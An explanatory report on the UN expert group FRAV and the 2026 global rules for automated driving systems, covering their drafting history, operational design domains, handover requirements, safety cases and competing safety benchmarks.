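# FRAV and the UN safety requirements for automated driving systems

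## What FRAV was and what became of its work

FRAV, short for Functional Requirements for Automated and Autonomous Vehicles, was an informal group of experts at the United Nations. From 2019 it worked out what a self-driving vehicle must be able to do before a government allows it on the road. FRAV could not make law. It wrote guidelines and merged them with those of a sister group on testing. A successor group turned the merged guidelines into legal text. On 24 June 2026 governments meeting in Geneva voted for that text, the first worldwide rules for automated driving.

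The vote took place in the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, known by its document code, WP.29. The forum is part of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), but its membership extends well beyond Europe. According to SpaceDaily, it dates from 1952 and meets three times a year, with carmakers and technology companies attending alongside governments. Six working parties prepare its decisions. GRVA, the working party for automated and connected vehicles, has existed since June 2018. *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), from the US vehicle-safety regulator NHTSA, gives GRVA's main purpose as developing common performance requirements and assessment methods for such vehicles. NHTSA (the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration) leads the US delegation at WP.29. GRVA leaves detailed drafting to informal groups that report to it, and FRAV was one of these.

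### Two treaties and some vocabulary

WP.29 writes vehicle rules under two main treaties, and much of the confusion about what governments adopted in June 2026 comes from treating the two treaties as one.

The 1958 Agreement works by type approval and mutual recognition. An authority in one country examines a type of vehicle before it goes on sale and certifies that it meets a UN Regulation. The other countries that apply the Regulation then accept the certificate without further checks. The 1998 Agreement produces Global Technical Regulations, which each member state adopts into law by its own procedures, with no mutual recognition. That suits the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles without advance approval and the regulator steps in afterwards if the vehicles do not meet federal standards.

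Membership overlaps untidily. Japan and the European Union belong to both treaties, while the US, Canada and China belong only to the later one. Australia is a party to the 1958 Agreement but issues no type approvals, a peculiarity its delegate raised at GRVA in January 2026, according to the minutes in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). (GlobalAutoRegs is a website that archives the papers of WP.29 and its groups.)

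An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that together perform the whole driving task on a sustained basis, without a human supervising. The definition on GlobalAutoRegs limits this task, called the dynamic driving task (DDT), to "real-time operational and tactical functions". These include steering, braking, and watching and responding to the road, but not choosing where to go. The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions a system is designed for, such as road type, speed, weather and time of day. SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into levels, and an ADS is any system at Level 3 or above. At Level 3, the system drives within its ODD, but a person must be ready to take over when prompted. At Level 4, it can bring the vehicle to safety without that person. A Level 5 system can drive wherever and whenever a human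 driver reasonably could.

"Functional requirements" is easy to confuse with "functional safety", a term the car industry takes from the standard ISO 26262. There it means protection against hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical or electronic parts, such as a failed brake controller. An ADS could satisfy that standard, with every part working as designed, and still pull out in front of a motorcycle whose speed it had misjudged. FRAV's remit covered everything the system must do in traffic and towards the people in the vehicle, including coping with faults.

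### From a German proposal to the 2024 guidelines

By spring 2019, WP.29 had agreed on the general approach of a framework document on automated vehicles, which gave its working parties a list of topics and deliverables. Germany proposed a group for the functional requirements on 31 May, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for an Informal Working Group on Functional Requirements* (2019). Within a month, WP.29 adopted terms of reference for FRAV and its sister group, Validation Methods for Automated Driving (VMAD). According to the minutes in GlobalAutoRegs' *Functional Requirements for Automated Vehicles* (2019), two industry associations, OICA for carmakers and CLEPA for European suppliers, raised concerns about VMAD's draft terms but not FRAV's. FRAV first met on 23 September 2019.

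FRAV's co-chairs were Chunmei Chen of China, Richard Damm of Germany and Ezana Wondimneh of the United States. The secretary, John Creamer, came from the American Automotive Policy Council, a trade association of US carmakers. Chen (2021) explained in *IWG on FRAV* that FRAV was to define the requirements, down to pass/fail performance levels, and VMAD the procedures for testing and assessing them. For example, FRAV would decide what counts as a safe response to a car cutting in, and VMAD would decide how an authority checks whether a system responds that way. This let two large groups work in parallel, but they would have to fit their results together later.

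More than 100 experts had taken part by March 2020, when the group presented its first points of consensus to WP.29. The paper, *Common Functional Performance Requirements for Automated Driving Systems and ADS-Equipped Vehicles* (GlobalAutoRegs, 2020), includes a disclaimer that it is not a proposal for legal requirements, "formal or otherwise". Much of the early work was on terminology. The experts discouraged "autonomous" as misleading, although their group's name included it. They preferred "minimal risk manoeuvre" to "minimum" because a vehicle in trouble can only choose the best option available on the road at that moment. They left open how to define the ODD.

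According to the document list on GlobalAutoRegs, the governments of the UK, Japan, Canada, France, China and the Netherlands sent in drafting proposals over the following years, as did OICA, CLEPA and SAE. The German and Chinese research institutes BASt and CATARC also submitted papers, as did the European Transport Safety Council, a campaigning organisation. Waymo, the US robotaxi company, submitted a paper on its safety case and reference models in July 2023. Industry was therefore involved in the drafting throughout, as it is across WP.29, though governments held all three chairs.

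Progress was slower than some members wanted. When WP.29 took up FRAV's draft in March 2022, the European Commission fully supported it and said the EU had already drawn on its concepts for its own legislation. The US delegate, whose government co-chaired FRAV, replied that the text was not mature enough to issue as an official document. The minutes collected in GlobalAutoRegs' *Revised Framework document on automated/autonomous vehicles* (2019) record both statements. At the same session, OICA pointed out that many existing UN rules refer to a driver and might not fit a vehicle without one, and WP.29 asked its working parties to screen them all.

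In May 2023, FRAV sent GRVA an interim text that lacked the part on users and the human-machine interface. GRVA endorsed the complete version at its session of 25–29 September 2023, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2023). By then, FRAV and VMAD were merging their work. FRAV held its 44th session in Tokyo on 13 December 2023, alongside joint meetings with VMAD on an integrated document.

GlobalAutoRegs' *Guidelines and recommendations for Automated Driving System safety requirements* (2024) dates the 2024 guidelines to 16 April 2024. The two groups had intended them for WP.29's June 2024 session, which is probably why June sometimes appears as the date of endorsement. But members kept proposing amendments, and WP.29 did not endorse the guidelines until its session of 11–15 November 2024, according to the minutes in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2024).

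### Turning guidelines into law

The Informal Working Group on Automated Driving Systems took over FRAV's work. Its mandate, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Informal Working Group on Automated Driving Systems*, was to draft a Global Technical Regulation and a UN Regulation by mid-2026. It had six co-chairs, twice as many as FRAV. GRVA adopted both drafts at its session of 19–23 January 2026. Canada's delegate recalled that the work had begun a decade earlier, and the US delegate announced that the United States would put the draft out for public comment.

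NHTSA requested public comment on 23 January, allowing 30 days for responses. It asked whether the requirements were feasible and useful, whether they conflicted with existing US safety standards, how they might affect innovation, and what data supported or challenged them. NHTSA said it wanted the comments to inform the US position before the vote, including how that position might relate to future domestic action.

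According to the minutes in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's delegate, a co-chair of the drafting group, told WP.29 in March that the drafts rely more on the manufacturer's safety management system, its safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough) and monitoring after sale than on strict pass/fail tests. This departs from the 2021 plan, in which pass/fail requirements were FRAV's half of the work.

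GRVA's experts made the last corrections to the texts in May 2026, adding the agreed content of a working paper that the drafting group had left out. They also considered a proposal from the organisation Sentient Futures to count animals among "other road users". Some experts asked whether a system would then have to respond to insects, and the experts postponed the question until July, after the vote.

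On 24 June 2026 WP.29's members voted twice, once under each treaty. *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, an AFP report published by CTV News, states that more than half of the 62 parties to the 1958 Agreement took part in the first vote, which was unanimous, and that thirteen countries, including the US, Canada and China, voted to add the same rules to the 1998 Agreement. Damm, who by then chaired GRVA, the working party responsible for the text, told AFP that winning over every large market had not meant weakening the safety requirements. The screening that OICA had asked for in 2022 led to 92 amendments that adapt older regulations to vehicles with an ADS, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026).

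### When the rules take effect, and for whom

Press accounts disagree about the rules' starting date. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that entry into force was expected in "roughly one month". *UNECE adopts first ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), from ERTICO, a European partnership for intelligent transport, gave this as late July 2026. GRVA's secretary, François Guichard, gave AFP a date of January 2027.

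Guichard was right about UN Regulation No. 185, the instrument under the 1958 Agreement. Under the treaty, the text approved in the June vote is still a draft. The UN Secretary-General, as keeper of the treaty, notified the parties of it on 30 July 2026, and they have six months to object. The Regulation will be adopted unless more than one-fifth of them do, and it will enter into force the same day (United Nations, 2026). Blocking it would take objections from 13 of the 62 parties, which looks unlikely after a unanimous vote. WP.29's status report of 17 November, as summarized on GlobalAutoRegs, gives the date of entry into force as 28 January 2027. Even then, the Regulation will not bind a country that has objected or has given notice that it will not apply it yet.

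Global Technical Regulation No. 26, the instrument under the 1998 Agreement, was established by the vote on 24 June 2026. It has no single date of effect across countries, because manufacturers only have to comply with it once a country has written it into national law. "One month" is therefore wrong for both instruments.

The United States has to consider the text. As NHTSA describes the procedure, each party to the 1998 Agreement should start a domestic process for incorporating all or part of the regulation, and a party that concludes it cannot do so must notify WP.29 in writing and explain why. The procedure does not require NHTSA to issue a rule. The US also does not have to accept an approval that a German or Japanese authority grants under Regulation No. 185, although an American manufacturer can seek one in order to sell in countries that apply it. In October 2026, NHTSA told the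 drafting group, in a paper summarised on GlobalAutoRegs, that it had opened a docket on 31 July to update its voluntary guidance on automated driving, with comments due by 31 July 2027. The guidance would not be binding, but its possible chapters include safety management systems and safety cases, which the new regulation also covers. China's delegate, by contrast, told GRVA in January of a national regulation based on the draft, with additional and more detailed provisions.

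### What is still to come

Rules that rely on a manufacturer's argument for safety leave much to the judgement of the authorities who assess it, and those in different countries may reach different conclusions. A Guidance and Interpretation Document is meant to reduce these differences without adding obligations. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026), GRVA sent the document to WP.29 at its session of 14–18 September 2026, for consideration in November and possible adoption in March 2027. If both timetables hold, Regulation No. 185 will be in force for some weeks before its official guidance exists. GRVA also set up a workshop where authorities and companies can compare how they apply the rules. Canada, France and Japan chaired its first meeting on 15 October.

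A second-phase group, ADS2, is responsible for amending the rules. Its first session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026 in The Hague. The agenda on GlobalAutoRegs includes user safety, monitoring after sale, assessment against a "competent and careful" driver, and end-to-end systems, in which a single AI model handles everything from perception to decision. Japan proposed the last topic in October because such models make it hard to see why a vehicle acted as it did or to reconstruct the cause of a crash. According to a request for authorization on GlobalAutoRegs, at least two rounds of amendments are expected, with interim drafts by January 2028 and final ones by January 2029.

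The list of work for this phase includes items left over from the merger of the FRAV and VMAD texts. In a paper of 30 September 2026, the UK identified requirements in Regulation No. 185 with no specific provision for assessing them, and assessment provisions with no matching requirement. The paper does not attribute the mismatch to the old split between the two groups, but one would expect this kind of fault when separate groups write the requirements and the tests. The UK has asked whether to align the assessment section with the rest of the regulation, simplify it or remove it.

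## What the system must do, and who sets the limits of its use

Both the 2024 guidelines and the 2026 rules divide driving situations into three kinds: nominal, where traffic is ordinary; critical, where there is a threat of collision; and failure, where the system itself has a fault. The 2026 rules specify what a system must achieve and leave the choice of sensors and software to the manufacturer.

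### Driving, and stopping when it cannot go on

In ordinary traffic, an ADS must follow the traffic rules, respond to relevant objects and events, react properly to priority vehicles such as ambulances, and avoid both collisions and "unreasonable disruption" to traffic, according to a summary of the draft by the US consumer organisation Consumer Reports (2026) in its comments to NHTSA. The guidance document is meant to interpret words like "unreasonable". A British proposal of April 2026, summarised on GlobalAutoRegs, explains that a vehicle may join from a slip road, slow for a traffic light or wait to turn across oncoming traffic, even though other drivers then have to adjust their speed. Another British proposal covers instructions from "road-safety agents", such as police officers, who may order a vehicle to pull over or keep off a road. The system needs a strategy for detecting and responding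 to such orders, but it can hand over to a person on board, and the manufacturer can also rely on remote staff or let the officer drive.

In a critical situation, the system must reduce the harm from a collision it cannot avoid, then stay where it is unless a road-safety agent directs otherwise. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), the US trade association for carmakers and their suppliers, objected that the requirement to stay in place seems to depend on help being nearby, but emergency response times vary widely across the country.

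When the system can no longer drive safely, it must bring the vehicle to a "mitigated risk condition". A British paper of September 2026, available on GlobalAutoRegs, lists collisions, faults, a remote command to stop, leaving the ODD, and a person's failure to take over as possible reasons. The term is new. FRAV's experts spoke of "minimal" risk manoeuvres in 2020, and *Minimal risk condition* (2023), from the standards body BSI, defined the corresponding condition as a "stable, stopped condition". Consumer Reports was still writing "minimal" in February 2026, and in May the drafting group had to replace a leftover "minimal risk manoeuvre" in an annex to the Global Technical Regulation, according to GlobalAutoRegs. "Mitigated" is a weaker claim than "minimal", because a car that stops in a motorway lane after its sensors fail has reduced the risk of driving on blind but still faces more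 than minimal risk. In practice little has changed, since the vehicle still comes to a stop.

The requirements are less clear about where the vehicle should stop. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* says they specify when a vehicle must reach a mitigated risk condition, but not how or where. Under the proposed guidance, the vehicle should come to a full stop with the parking brake on. The examples given are stopping in the lane, stopping on the shoulder, and leaving the highway for the nearest parking spot. These options differ greatly in danger. In an April 2026 paper on GlobalAutoRegs, SAE pointed out that the rules do not require a manufacturer to report a stop in an unsafe place, because they do not define an unsafe place. In July the drafting group removed the choice of stopping place from its guidance on reportable failures and postponed the question of what happens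 when that choice contributes to a crash. A vehicle that stops in a live lane may therefore count as having reached its mitigated risk condition, if the manufacturer foresaw such a stop in its safety case.

China's mandatory national standard, published on 30 July 2026, goes further. It applies to new vehicle types from July 2027. According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary, a Level 3 system must be able to change lanes and must aim to stop at the roadside. It may stop in its own lane if a severe failure makes the roadside unsafe. The English summary calls this a "minimum risk maneuver", a term FRAV had rejected.

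### Handing over to a person

The rules separate features that depend on a fallback user, a person who must be ready to take over, from those that do not. If there is one, the system must keep checking that this person is "awake" and "correctly seated". The Alliance for Automotive Innovation supports the principle but wants definitions. It also warned that monitoring cameras work inconsistently in some light and with some eyewear, and that several US states restrict the collection of biometric data.

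Since the vote, governments have wanted to revise the handover rules more than any other part of the text. In September and October 2026, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council submitted amendments, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises. They found that the text is unclear about when a handover begins and could be read as requiring the system to give up control whenever the user asks. They also want an explicit requirement to stop the vehicle if too little time remains for the fallback user to take over. Under their proposals, the system would give a visual signal together with a sound or vibration, and strengthen the warning if the user did not respond. It would release control gradually and take it back if the vehicle became unsafe. It would also suspend any entertainment that the car allows only during automated driving, such as a film on the dashboard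 screen.

### What the manufacturer must show

A manufacturer must run a safety management system, which is the set of procedures and responsibilities for finding and controlling risks over the life of the product. It must also write a safety case for each feature. The safety case consists of claims (such as that the vehicle stops for stationary cars), arguments for those claims, and evidence for those arguments from simulation, test tracks and public roads. A type approval authority reviews the safety case under Regulation No. 185, and a designated assessor may do so under the Global Technical Regulation, depending on the country, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Once vehicles are on the road, the manufacturer must promptly notify the authorities of critical occurrences and send periodic reports on wider trends.

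Consumer Reports fears that without independent evaluation a safety case would become a "documentation exercise". The Alliance for Automotive Innovation opposes review before sale in the United States, partly because, in its view, no country has the technical capacity to assess safety cases in the depth the rules require. If the Alliance is right about capacity, Consumer Reports' concern is more serious, because an authority that cannot follow a safety case has to rely on the manufacturer's claims. The rules also require an independent review of the safety case, but the Alliance noted that the draft did not specify whether the reviewer could work for the manufacturer.

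### From a list to a method

FRAV began by collecting proposed requirements from its members. It had a raw list after its second session, in January 2020, which GlobalAutoRegs archives, and by October Japan was sorting 142 candidates. Any such list is difficult to write because "automated driving system" covers very different machines. Suppose a system takes half a second to react and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared. Its stopping distance is *vt* + *v*²/2*a*, where *v* is speed, *t* reaction time and *a* braking. At 108 km/h, or 30 metres per second, it travels 15 metres before braking and 75 while braking, so it must recognise a stationary car from 90 metres away. A campus shuttle at 18 km/h, with the same reaction time and braking, needs less than 5 metres. Requiring 90 metres of every system would burden the shuttle unnecessarily, but an authority could not check compliance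 with a requirement that was only to "detect obstacles in good time".

FRAV standardised how requirements are derived. By autumn 2021 its framework started from the manufacturer's description of each system, with limits on use that an authority could measure and verify, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *(IWG FRAV): Status report* (2021). The group wrote general safety requirements first and planned to work out the technical specifications with VMAD, whose traffic scenarios would be used to test them. GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidelines and Recommendations concerning Safety Requirements for Automated Driving Systems* (2022) calls this an "ODD-based approach to verifiable criteria". It has four steps: describing the ODD, working out what the system must be able to do there, building scenarios that require those behaviours, and setting checkable criteria.

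A hypothetical manufacturer offers a motorway feature for use in daylight and light rain, with a driver on board as the fallback user. The ODD description has to set numerical limits, such as a maximum of 108 km/h on a dry road, 90 km/h in rain, and no more than 2.5 millimetres of rain an hour. The speed limit depends on the weather, and proposed guidance on GlobalAutoRegs would have manufacturers describe such links between ODD values. On a motorway the system will have to deal with merging traffic and stationary vehicles. Because weather limits its use, it must also be able to detect changes in the weather.

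The first scenario is a cut-in on a dry road. The system is driving at 30 metres per second when a car moving at 20 metres per second pulls in 25 metres ahead. During the system's half-second reaction time, the gap shrinks by 5 metres. To lose the 10 metres per second of closing speed within the remaining 20 metres, the system must brake at 2.5 metres per second squared, which is moderate. The criterion could be that it does so without contact. If the car pulled in only 10 metres ahead, the system would have to brake at 10 metres per second squared, which is more than most cars can manage even on a dry road. The hardest cut-in that a system must handle without contact lies somewhere between these two cases and depends on what a good human driver could have avoided.

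Next, the system comes upon a stopped car while driving at 90 km/h in light rain. The wet road limits braking to 5 metres per second squared, so the system needs 75 metres to stop. The criterion is therefore that, in rain of 2.5 millimetres an hour, the sensors must recognise a stationary car from at least 75 metres, plus whatever margin the manufacturer can justify.

A cloudburst can take a vehicle out of its operational design domain (ODD) within seconds. Suppose that heavy rain cuts the sensors' range to 50 metres and the available braking to 4 metres per second squared. At 90 km/h the vehicle needs about 91 metres to stop, so it might not detect an obstacle in time. It has to slow to roughly 65 km/h, ask the driver to take over, and stop in a sensible place if the driver does not respond. The criteria might allow two seconds to detect the rain, a few more to reach the lower speed, and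 ten for the handover. Throughout, the system is driving in conditions it was not designed for, so its duties must extend beyond the ODD. The European Commission has therefore proposed guidance under which an authority can run its own tests inside the ODD, at its boundary or outside it.

The method sets no point at which a manufacturer can stop adding scenarios. Under a further Commission proposal, authorities would judge coverage by the operating environment, the behaviours tested, the types of scenario and the rules of the road, though according to the proposal none of these is enough by itself. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation complained that manufacturers must cover "reasonably foreseeable" situations without being told how many scenarios suffice, which leaves them with an "infinite test space". Without a list to finish, a manufacturer has to persuade an assessor that it has done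 enough, which is a real drawback of this method.

### Who draws the boundary

Everything else follows from the ODD, so whoever writes it has a large influence on the test. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *FRAV functional requirements* (2020), a May 2020 draft had the manufacturer describe an ODD for each feature. GlobalAutoRegs' *FRAV informal group status report* (2020) records that by September FRAV had agreed that the manufacturer defines the ODD, that the regulator can potentially restrict it, and that each feature has its own. A car could therefore have one set of limits for its motorway feature and another for parking itself.

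China proposed replacing the ODD with "operational design conditions" because the ODD did not cover the driver's state, according to the March 2020 minutes on GlobalAutoRegs. The concern was reasonable, since even a dry, empty motorway is unsafe for a Level 3 system if the person who must take over is asleep. At the same meeting, the UK asked whether FRAV had settled on "operational design domain" or "operational domain". The minutes do not record the UK's reasoning, but "operational domain" would suggest the conditions a vehicle actually meets rather than those its maker designed it for. Japan put forward elements for describing an ODD, and the industry associations OICA and CLEPA proposed a framework based on it. FRAV kept the ODD and dealt with the person on board separately, through requirements that depend on whether someone is a passenger, a fallback user or a driver. The 2026 rules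 meet much of China's concern by requiring the system to monitor the fallback user.

There is a good case for letting manufacturers set the operational design domain (ODD). They know what their sensors can do, and a regulator who fixed the permitted domains in advance would have to guess which products companies will build. Manufacturers can also start with a narrow ODD. The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators (AAMVA, 2026), whose members run driver licensing and vehicle registration, recommends starting in controlled, well-mapped places and widening the ODD as safety data accumulate.

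The worry is that a manufacturer can make the test easier by choosing a narrow ODD, which removes the difficult scenarios. The regulator's power to restrict the ODD can't prevent this, because it can only make the ODD narrower. But a feature with a narrow ODD, such as one that can't operate in light rain, will sell badly. It will also reach the edge of its ODD more often, so the manufacturer has more handovers and stops to prove safe.

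Vagueness seems to me the more serious problem of the two.

If the ODD in the example said only "light rain", the manufacturer could test in drizzle and, after a crash in a shower, argue that the rain had not been light. An SAE proposal on GlobalAutoRegs would make this argument more useful to manufacturers, because it would treat a performance problem as an unreasonable risk only if the risk arises within the declared ODD.

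The Alliance for Automotive Innovation sees little need for more rules on specifying an ODD, since an international standard, ISO 34503, already covers it. The association also argues that manufacturers gain from precision because a loose definition increases the validation they must do. That holds if assessors make manufacturers cover every unclear case. But the association complains in the same comments that the rules set no threshold for "sufficient" validation, and without one an assessor will struggle to require extra validation for a loose definition. The drafting group evidently thinks more work is needed, since it listed a taxonomy for ODD descriptions among the matters that the first version of the rules did not address. A shared vocabulary would make descriptions easier to compare, but it would not settle how precise or how wide an ODD has to be.

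Data from the road could show that a system's ODD does little to limit its use in practice. Consumer Reports wants US crash reports to state whether the system was outside its ODD, whether it had asked a person to intervene, and whether remote staff were involved. It also wants the miles driven with the system engaged, because crash counts mean little without them. AAMVA has asked NHTSA to add the ODD question to its crash-report form.

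### Two clauses without exceptions

Most of the requirements leave room for judgement, but two clauses in the draft that NHTSA published do not. One states that "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause collisions", and the other requires the system to comply with traffic rules. The list of final corrections to the Global Technical Regulation, available on GlobalAutoRegs, changes neither clause.

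The Alliance for Automotive Innovation said the first clause is unachievable because sensors can be blocked, other people behave unpredictably, and no vehicle can stop instantly. It added that US law requires safety standards to be written in objective terms that a manufacturer can test against. It also said that an absolute duty, combined with the documents a US court can order a company to hand over, would expose manufacturers to an unprecedented legal burden.

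Part of this objection does not account for the word "cause". If a pedestrian steps out from behind a van two metres ahead of a vehicle that is driving properly, and the vehicle hits them, its driving did not necessarily cause the collision. The blocked sensor supports the objection better, because if dirt covers a camera and the vehicle runs into a cyclist, its driving did cause the collision, however careful the engineers were. Taken literally, the clause is also stricter than the general standard of a competent and careful human driver, since even such drivers occasionally cause crashes.

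The draft has a footnote on how complex it is to analyse causation, but the trade association replies that the requirement is still absolute. In May 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs, SAE suggested for the guidance document that a manufacturer should analyse the root cause of any collision during its real-world tests or the authority's confirmatory tests. If the ADS played a role, the manufacturer would have to show before approval how it had dealt with the causes. Collisions after sale would go through the reporting system, subject to the law of the country where they happened. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* records another proposal, to stop listing "collision" as an example of failure to meet the requirements, because the ADS does not cause every collision and cannot avoid every one.

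SAE reads the ban as a duty to investigate and repair. An approval authority can apply this reading because it can weigh the explanation before it decides. The reading fits the United States less well because no authority there decides before sale. In the United States, the trade association would replace the clause with a ban on unreasonable risk. Consumer Reports notes that US findings of unreasonable risk come mainly from NHTSA's powers over defects and non-compliance, so what the substitute prohibits would often become clear only after vehicles were on the road.

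The American groups split differently over the traffic-rule clause. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation accepts it as a design objective but not as a federal standard. States and localities write traffic law, much of it calls for discretion, and the association considers it impracticable to maintain a different software version for every jurisdiction. AAMVA wants a firmer, more explicit duty to follow all traffic law wherever the vehicle is driving. It also wants regular software updates and a way for local authorities to tell operators about school zones and roadworks.

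Human drivers cross state lines without a new licence, and the public expects them to obey the signs there. A robotaxi company can also limit the problem by restricting its ODD to one city and learning that city's rules. A carmaker that sells to private owners across a continent cannot do this, so the objection about scale is strong in its case. The objection about discretion is weaker than it looks, because the clause requires compliance "in accordance with the application of relevant law", which arguably allows for the way police and courts apply a rule in practice. The trade association itself suggests that manufacturers use their safety management systems to collect and integrate changes in traffic law. NHTSA may address the question in its voluntary guidance. GlobalAutoRegs reports that "Adherence to Multi-Jurisdictional Laws" is a possible chapter.

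## How safe is safe enough

Even a well-built ADS will be involved in crashes if it drives enough kilometres, so an authority has to decide how much risk it will tolerate. According to *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), published by Connected Automated Driving, a European website on vehicle automation, the 2026 rules set a general requirement that an ADS must be free from unreasonable safety risk and must perform at least at the level of a competent and careful human driver. Some companies and governments wanted a different standard, either a fall in total harm or the best performance that technology allows. Some safety researchers want several tests at once.

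### The competent and careful driver

Japan addressed the overall level of safety several times in 2020. GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project* lists a Japanese proposal for an overall safety requirement in September, a "concept" for such requirements on 13 October, and a paper on principles for the overall level of safety on 17 November. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS overall level of safety principles* (2020) links the November paper to "Human driver performance model", which Japan submitted the same day. The link suggests that Japan wanted to derive the required level of safety from what human drivers can do.

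There is a good argument for judging automated vehicles against a good human driver. WP.29's 2019 framework document on automated vehicles set the aim that they should not cause injuries or deaths that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. Applying that aim requires specifying who could have prevented the crash, and a good human driver is the obvious choice because pedestrians and other drivers already rely on people to drive well. The standard also applies equally to systems that use cameras and systems that use lasers.

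British courts have long judged drivers against an imagined one. Under the Road Traffic Act 1988, driving is careless if it falls below what one would expect of a competent and careful driver. Magistrates apply this test without a numerical threshold. It requires both skill and caution, since a driver can have one without the other. UN News described the 2026 benchmark as a "competent human driver", which leaves out the requirement for attention and restraint.

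The UK has written this benchmark into its law on self-driving vehicles. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, ministers must prepare a statement of safety principles with two aims. Authorised vehicles should be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and road safety in Great Britain should be better than it would be without them.

The benchmark's main weakness is that nobody can observe this driver, and reasonable people disagree about what the driver would do. Suppose a child steps out from between parked cars, 15 metres ahead. A driver who takes one second to react and then brakes at 8 metres per second squared stops in about 13 metres from 30 km/h and 19 metres from 40 km/h. Both speeds could pass for careful on many streets, but the benchmark driver would hit the child only at the higher one.

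### Less harm overall

Supporters of a positive risk balance judge a system by its results across all its driving. In 2017, Germany's ethics commission on automated driving concluded that licensing automated systems is justifiable only if it is expected to reduce harm compared with human driving. *Safety First for Automated Driving*, a 2019 white paper that BMW Group published with Intel, Infineon, Volkswagen and others, brought together design and testing methods meant to provide evidence of a positive risk balance compared with average human driving performance.

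FRAV considered similar language in a 2020 draft, which included a requirement for performance equal to or safer than a human driver's. The requirement was in square brackets, which UN drafters put around text they have not agreed on. The phrase fits a positive risk balance, but it doesn't specify which human driver to use for comparison, or whether to compare single situations or whole fleets.

There is a strong moral case for approving an automated driving system once its expected harm is lower than that of human drivers over the same amount of driving. Expected harm is the frequency of each type of crash multiplied by its severity, summed over all types. A regulator who keeps a safer system off the roads until it improves further accepts deaths that the system would have prevented.

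A safety standard based on human driving has to specify which drivers it means. The average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone. Suppose such drivers cover 5% of all kilometres and crash ten times as often per kilometre as everyone else. If attentive drivers crash at rate *r*, the average is 0.95*r* + 0.05 × 10*r*, or 1.45*r*. A system that only matched the average would crash 45% more often than an attentive driver, so careful drivers would be less safe using it than driving themselves.

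In the UK, the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission consulted the public on this choice before Parliament legislated. Their 2022 joint report discussed three options: a system as safe as a competent and careful driver, one as safe as a driver who does not cause a fault accident, and one safer than the average driver. Some respondents considered all three too low, although a driver who never causes an accident is already close to an ideal. The commissions also discussed how fairly a standard distributes risk. The total number of crashes cannot show this, because a rise in one kind of crash can be hidden by a larger fall in another.

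The two aims in the British Act show that the approaches can produce opposite results. An automated taxi that was as safe as a careful driver on every trip would meet the first aim, but it might still fail the second by worsening road safety as a whole, if it was cheap enough to draw large numbers of people off trains.

### The best that technology allows

Germany submitted a paper titled "ADS performance requirements based on the state-of-the-art" on the same day in October 2020 that Japan submitted its concept, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Such a requirement depends on what machines can achieve, regardless of how well humans drive.

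The example of the child between the parked cars shows why someone might want a state-of-the-art requirement. The human driver, travelling at 40 km/h, hits the child at about 28 km/h. A system with the same brakes that reacts in 0.2 seconds stops in about 10 metres, 5 metres short of the child. A manufacturer could program its system to react as slowly as a person and still match the careful driver, even though the car already had the equipment to avoid the collision. People would find that hard to forgive. A state-of-the-art requirement rules this out, and it becomes stricter as technology improves, without amendments to the regulation.

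A state-of-the-art requirement is hard to apply because the term is hard to define. German law alone has three grades of technical standard, which the Federal Constitutional Court distinguished in its 1978 ruling on the Kalkar nuclear reactor. They run from generally accepted engineering practice, through the state of the art, to the latest state of science and technology. If the best system on the market sets the requirement, one company's new sensor could make its rivals' products unacceptable, even those that are much safer than human drivers. Early in a technology's development, the best available system may also still be worse than a careful human driver. A state-of-the-art requirement therefore works better as an addition to a minimum standard based on human driving than as a replacement for it.

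### Absence of unreasonable risk

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation objects to the no-collision clause and wants the other half of the general requirement, the test of unreasonable risk, to govern. In its view, this test allows for crashes that happen even when the system works properly, but still sets a meaningful minimum standard of safety. The test also fits two standards that engineers already use: ISO 26262, which covers faults, and ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken but the sensors or software reach their limits.

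Consumer Reports notes that US law also uses the term "unreasonable risk" in its definition of motor vehicle safety. The EU's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles requires manufacturers to document that a system is free of unreasonable safety risks to occupants and other road users over its lifetime.

Comparing an automated system with one driver can also miss the risk of many cars making the same mistake at once. A flaw in a software update may cause thousands of cars to misjudge a junction on the same morning, whereas one person's misjudgement endangers one car. A society might reasonably refuse that risk even if the system performed as well on average as a careful driver.

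Regulations use "safety" and "risk" so loosely that the same words can set different requirements. ISO 26262 defines unreasonable risk as risk that society's moral concepts make unacceptable in a given context. UN Regulation No. 157, the earlier UN rule on automated lane keeping, defines it as any increase in overall risk compared with a competently and carefully driven manual vehicle. The EU regulation compares risk with that of manual driving in comparable transport services, but doesn't specify that the driving be competent and careful. A system could therefore meet the EU definition but fail the one in Regulation No. 157.

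The two halves of the 2026 requirement amount to almost the same test under the definition in Regulation No. 157, but under the ISO definition they are separate, and a system can pass one and fail the other. The phrase "unreasonable safety risk" is also muddled, since engineers usually define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk. This loose wording matters because a manufacturer has to build its whole argument for approval around it.

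### Several tests at once

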